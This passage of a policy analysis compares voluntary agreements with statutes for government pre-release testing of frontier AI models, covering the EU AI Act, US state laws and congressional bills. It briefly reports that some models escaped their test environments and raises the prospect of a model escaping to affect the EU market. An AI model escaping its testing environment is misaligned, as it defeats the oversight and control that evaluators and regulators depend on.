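This works only if the developer believes officials would act. If it thinks they would act only half the time, refusing carries an expected loss of 3, less than the 4 it would lose by granting access, so it refuses again. An agency with too few staff to run an evaluation is therefore weaker even in negotiations where it never mentions its legal powers.

### Regulation as a long contract

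*Regulation and Administered Contracts* (Goldberg 1976) treats regulation as a long-term contract between a firm and its customers as a group, with an agency to administer it. The economist Harold Demsetz had argued in 1968 that a city with room for only one water company did not need a regulator, because it could auction the right to supply water to whichever firm offered the lowest price.

*Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) explains Goldberg's reply. Pipes last for decades and are useless elsewhere, so a water company needs a long contract before it will lay them. Nobody can predict costs and demand that far ahead, so the contract will have gaps. To fill them, the city will need audits, price adjustments and a way to settle disputes, which is most of what a regulator provides. Goldberg concluded that "the problems are intrinsic to the service, not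 to the act of regulation itself".

American cities seem to have learned this by experience. Crocker and Masten cite research by George Priest on the 19th and early 20th centuries, when cities typically granted gas, water and tram companies franchises of 20 to 30 years. When companies performed poorly, cities first wrote more detailed contracts. When that failed, they wrote looser ones and left prices and other details to council committees or arbitrators, so the public utility commissions that followed in the early 1900s were less of a change than they appeared.

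Evidence from cable television is less favourable to regulation. A study of 92 Massachusetts communities found that companies mostly kept the promises they had made to win their franchises. In a national survey of 221 communities, those that regulated cable prices were less satisfied with several aspects of the service. But communities did not adopt regulation at random, so the survey does not show that regulation made the service worse.

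If Goldberg is right, a testing statute will not remove the gaps in testing agreements, because lawmakers know no more than contract drafters about the models of 2028. But while the developer usually fills the gaps in an agreement, a statute can let an agency fill them, and the developer has to go to court if it objects. This helps with unforeseen events, but much less with engineers who give vague answers, since an agency would find that as hard to prove as a contract partner would.

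Giving officials the last word also creates a risk for developers. Crocker and Masten describe a comparison of telecommunications in several countries, in which private companies kept investing only where enforced laws restrained regulators. A developer that feared arbitrary demands might similarly avoid building the tools that make deep access possible.

### Europe's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that gives officials access to models. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source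 code.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If it could gain €70 million by refusing, a 12% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it.

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

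The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July 2026. A decision demanding access must specify the technical means and the time limit. It may also set a minimum speed, so that a developer could not spoil a long test with a low rate limit. Access can extend to the model's weights, the servers that host it and anything the developer's employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal the test questions.

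These rules cover much of what is missing from the British memoranda. But the access still has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and a developer may disagree with the Commission about what is appropriate. Goldberg's argument implies that gaps of this kind will occur, but here the Commission decides first what counts as appropriate.

The Act does not require routine testing before every release, and it may not cover unreleased models at all, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act covers incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but that a Commission official thinks it could if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

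The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement. The Commission could therefore learn of a model early and block its launch without having a clear right to test it in between.

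Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to offer access. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. There is no public record of the Commission using its new powers to demand access to a model, so the two arrangements cannot yet be compared.

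On 29 August the AI Office sent developers its first binding requests for information, including questions about outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Developers must report such incidents, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some from the press, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

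The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Staffing may be a greater obstacle. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Developers may know this, which would make a formal demand less threatening.

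Under Article 93 of the Act, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen proceedings. The developer still helps write the terms, but it cannot end them by giving 30 days' notice.

### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, but none gives government testers access to models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1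 million. A developer earning $5 million a day from early release, as in the earlier examples, would earn that back in about five hours.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to ML Strategies, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, but the state itself would have no right to test a model.

Federal law may override these requirements. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this ban could cover all three laws. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.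 That is ten times its present budget. CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards, but it would still depend on developers' consent.

### The bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would go much further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether a model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations, but it could release the model anyway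 if the government missed its deadline.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, takes the opposite approach. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and ban developers from releasing an advanced system until they met their duties under the programme. The minimum fine would be $1 million per day of violation, according to the text on congress.wiki. A developer that gained $5 million a day from early release would still be $4 million a day better off if courts imposed only the minimum.

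Other proposals focus on blocking dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government stop a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the senators had published no text and that the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

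Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future, with more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model. These limits would protect developers from sudden orders like the one that shut down Fable 5, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in them. But the threshold might be hard to meet without good test results, which private evaluators would hold.

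The FRONTIER Act, from the sponsors of the June House draft, would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one used only by its developer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) does not count giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation as deployment. A developer could therefore share an unreleased model with testers without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

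| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What developers owe | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Access on formal demand, though perhaps not before market entry | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Nobody under this law |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Nobody under this law |
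| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure, plus independent audits from 2028 | Nobody under this law |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | NSA access for 30 days, possibly 60 | In effect the NSA, if it meets its deadline |
| S. 2938 | Introduced in the Senate | Participation in an Energy Department evaluation programme | The law bars release until the developer complies |
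| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | No published text in September | A duty of care; testing terms undecided | The federal government, subject to court challenge |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating privately | Outside evaluation, safety plans and incident reports | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; one sponsor is rewriting it | Audits, safety assessments and incident reports | The commerce secretary |

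None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, and President Trump could veto any bill that conflicted with his preference for self-policing.

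As of 4 December, Democrats had no clear consensus on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Senator Maria Cantwell wants continuous testing by the government and outside groups, but had not settled on penalties when she published her framework in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

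### Release by default

The American AI Security Act's deadline rule would write into law the remedy for slow testing suggested earlier for agreements, which is release by default once the deadline passes. If a model cannot launch until testers approve it, each day of delay costs the developer money but has almost no consequence for the testers. Officials even have a reason to delay, because they will have to explain themselves if they approve a model that later causes harm, while few people will notice if a safe model arrives a month late. Release by default gives testers a reason to finish on time, because they lose their influence over the model if they are too slow.

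The same rule gives developers a reason to overwhelm the testers. Suppose the NSA can complete three reviews every 30 days, and a developer submits eight versions of a model on the same day. Even with the full extension, the NSA can review only six, and the other two can be released without review. If officials choose which versions to review at random, there is a 25% chance that they will miss the most dangerous one. Without the extension, the chance is 62.5%.

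Officials could do better by using the developer's own test results to decide which version to examine first. But they could be overloaded even if no one intended it. The bill requires a new review after each substantial modification, and on 22 September 2026 alone, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them.

Testers could also abuse the rule. An agency about to run out of time could recommend "further safety work" on day 29 and so keep control of the release. To prevent this, the law could require each recommendation to identify a specific flaw that testers found.

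Several changes would make flooding harder. The law could treat versions of the same model as one submission and start the review period only when testers have working access. It could also let the agency extend the review by asking for more information, as in American merger control, where companies must normally wait 30 days to complete a deal and a request for information extends the wait. The law should limit the number of these requests, or a slow agency could extend every review. If the review period still ended before testing was finished, the developer could release the model to a small group of trusted partners first, which would give testers another chance to find a serious flaw before the public launch.

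### Why keep testing voluntary?

Agreements are quicker to change than laws. CAISI had renegotiated its first two within 21 months, whereas the European Commission could not enforce its access power until two years after the AI Act entered into force. A statute that listed particular tests would soon become outdated. Lawmakers can avoid much of this by putting only the duty to provide access in the statute and letting an agency set the terms for each model, as the EU does.

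Compulsion may also make developers less candid. An engineer helping a partner might mention a weakness nobody has asked about, while one answering a regulator will probably consult a lawyer first. This is a serious concern, but voluntary agreements don't guarantee candour either, especially since the Pentagon used Anthropic's openness about its restrictions against it. A statute could bar officials from using what they learn in testing to impose unrelated sanctions, which would protect developers more than a promise from one department.

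The shortage of expertise is another reason for caution. If the law required a full review of every update, the few people who can test a frontier model would spend much of their time on minor changes. Voluntary testing lets an institute choose the models that matter most. However, officials with the power to demand access would not have to use it every time, and a statute can also fund more testers.

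Some people object on principle to officials deciding whether a company may release a model. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, but they have not settled how far releasing an AI model counts as speech. The objection is a good argument against a broad licensing law but a weaker one against compulsory testing, because a law could require access and still leave the release decision to the developer, or let only a judge block a model.

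### Why make it compulsory?

The main weakness of a voluntary agreement is that a developer can leave when testing becomes inconvenient. No developer has publicly done so, but a developer can also avoid a test without leaving. UK AISI, for example, did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government could make refusal more expensive without a testing statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in May 2026 that only companies whose models passed a review should be eligible for government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. That would have little effect on a developer that did not want such contracts.

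A second reason to prefer a law is that anyone can read it. Outsiders cannot read CAISI's agreements or the White House framework, so they cannot tell whether a developer has broken its promises. But tests under a statute can still be secret. The EU rules protect business secrets, and the NSA would probably classify much of what it found. A statute would make testing more open only if it required officials to publish basic facts, such as which models they had tested and for how long.

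Voluntary testing also depends on goodwill, which not every developer will have. Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, accepted that responsible companies had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but argued that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". The record of cooperation partly answers his concern, since the largest developers have given testers a lot without being legally required to. But that record comes mostly from companies that chose to take part. Meta was not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements in May 2026, and it had not signed the EU's code of practice either. It could decline to submit its next model for testing in the United States without breaking any agreement.
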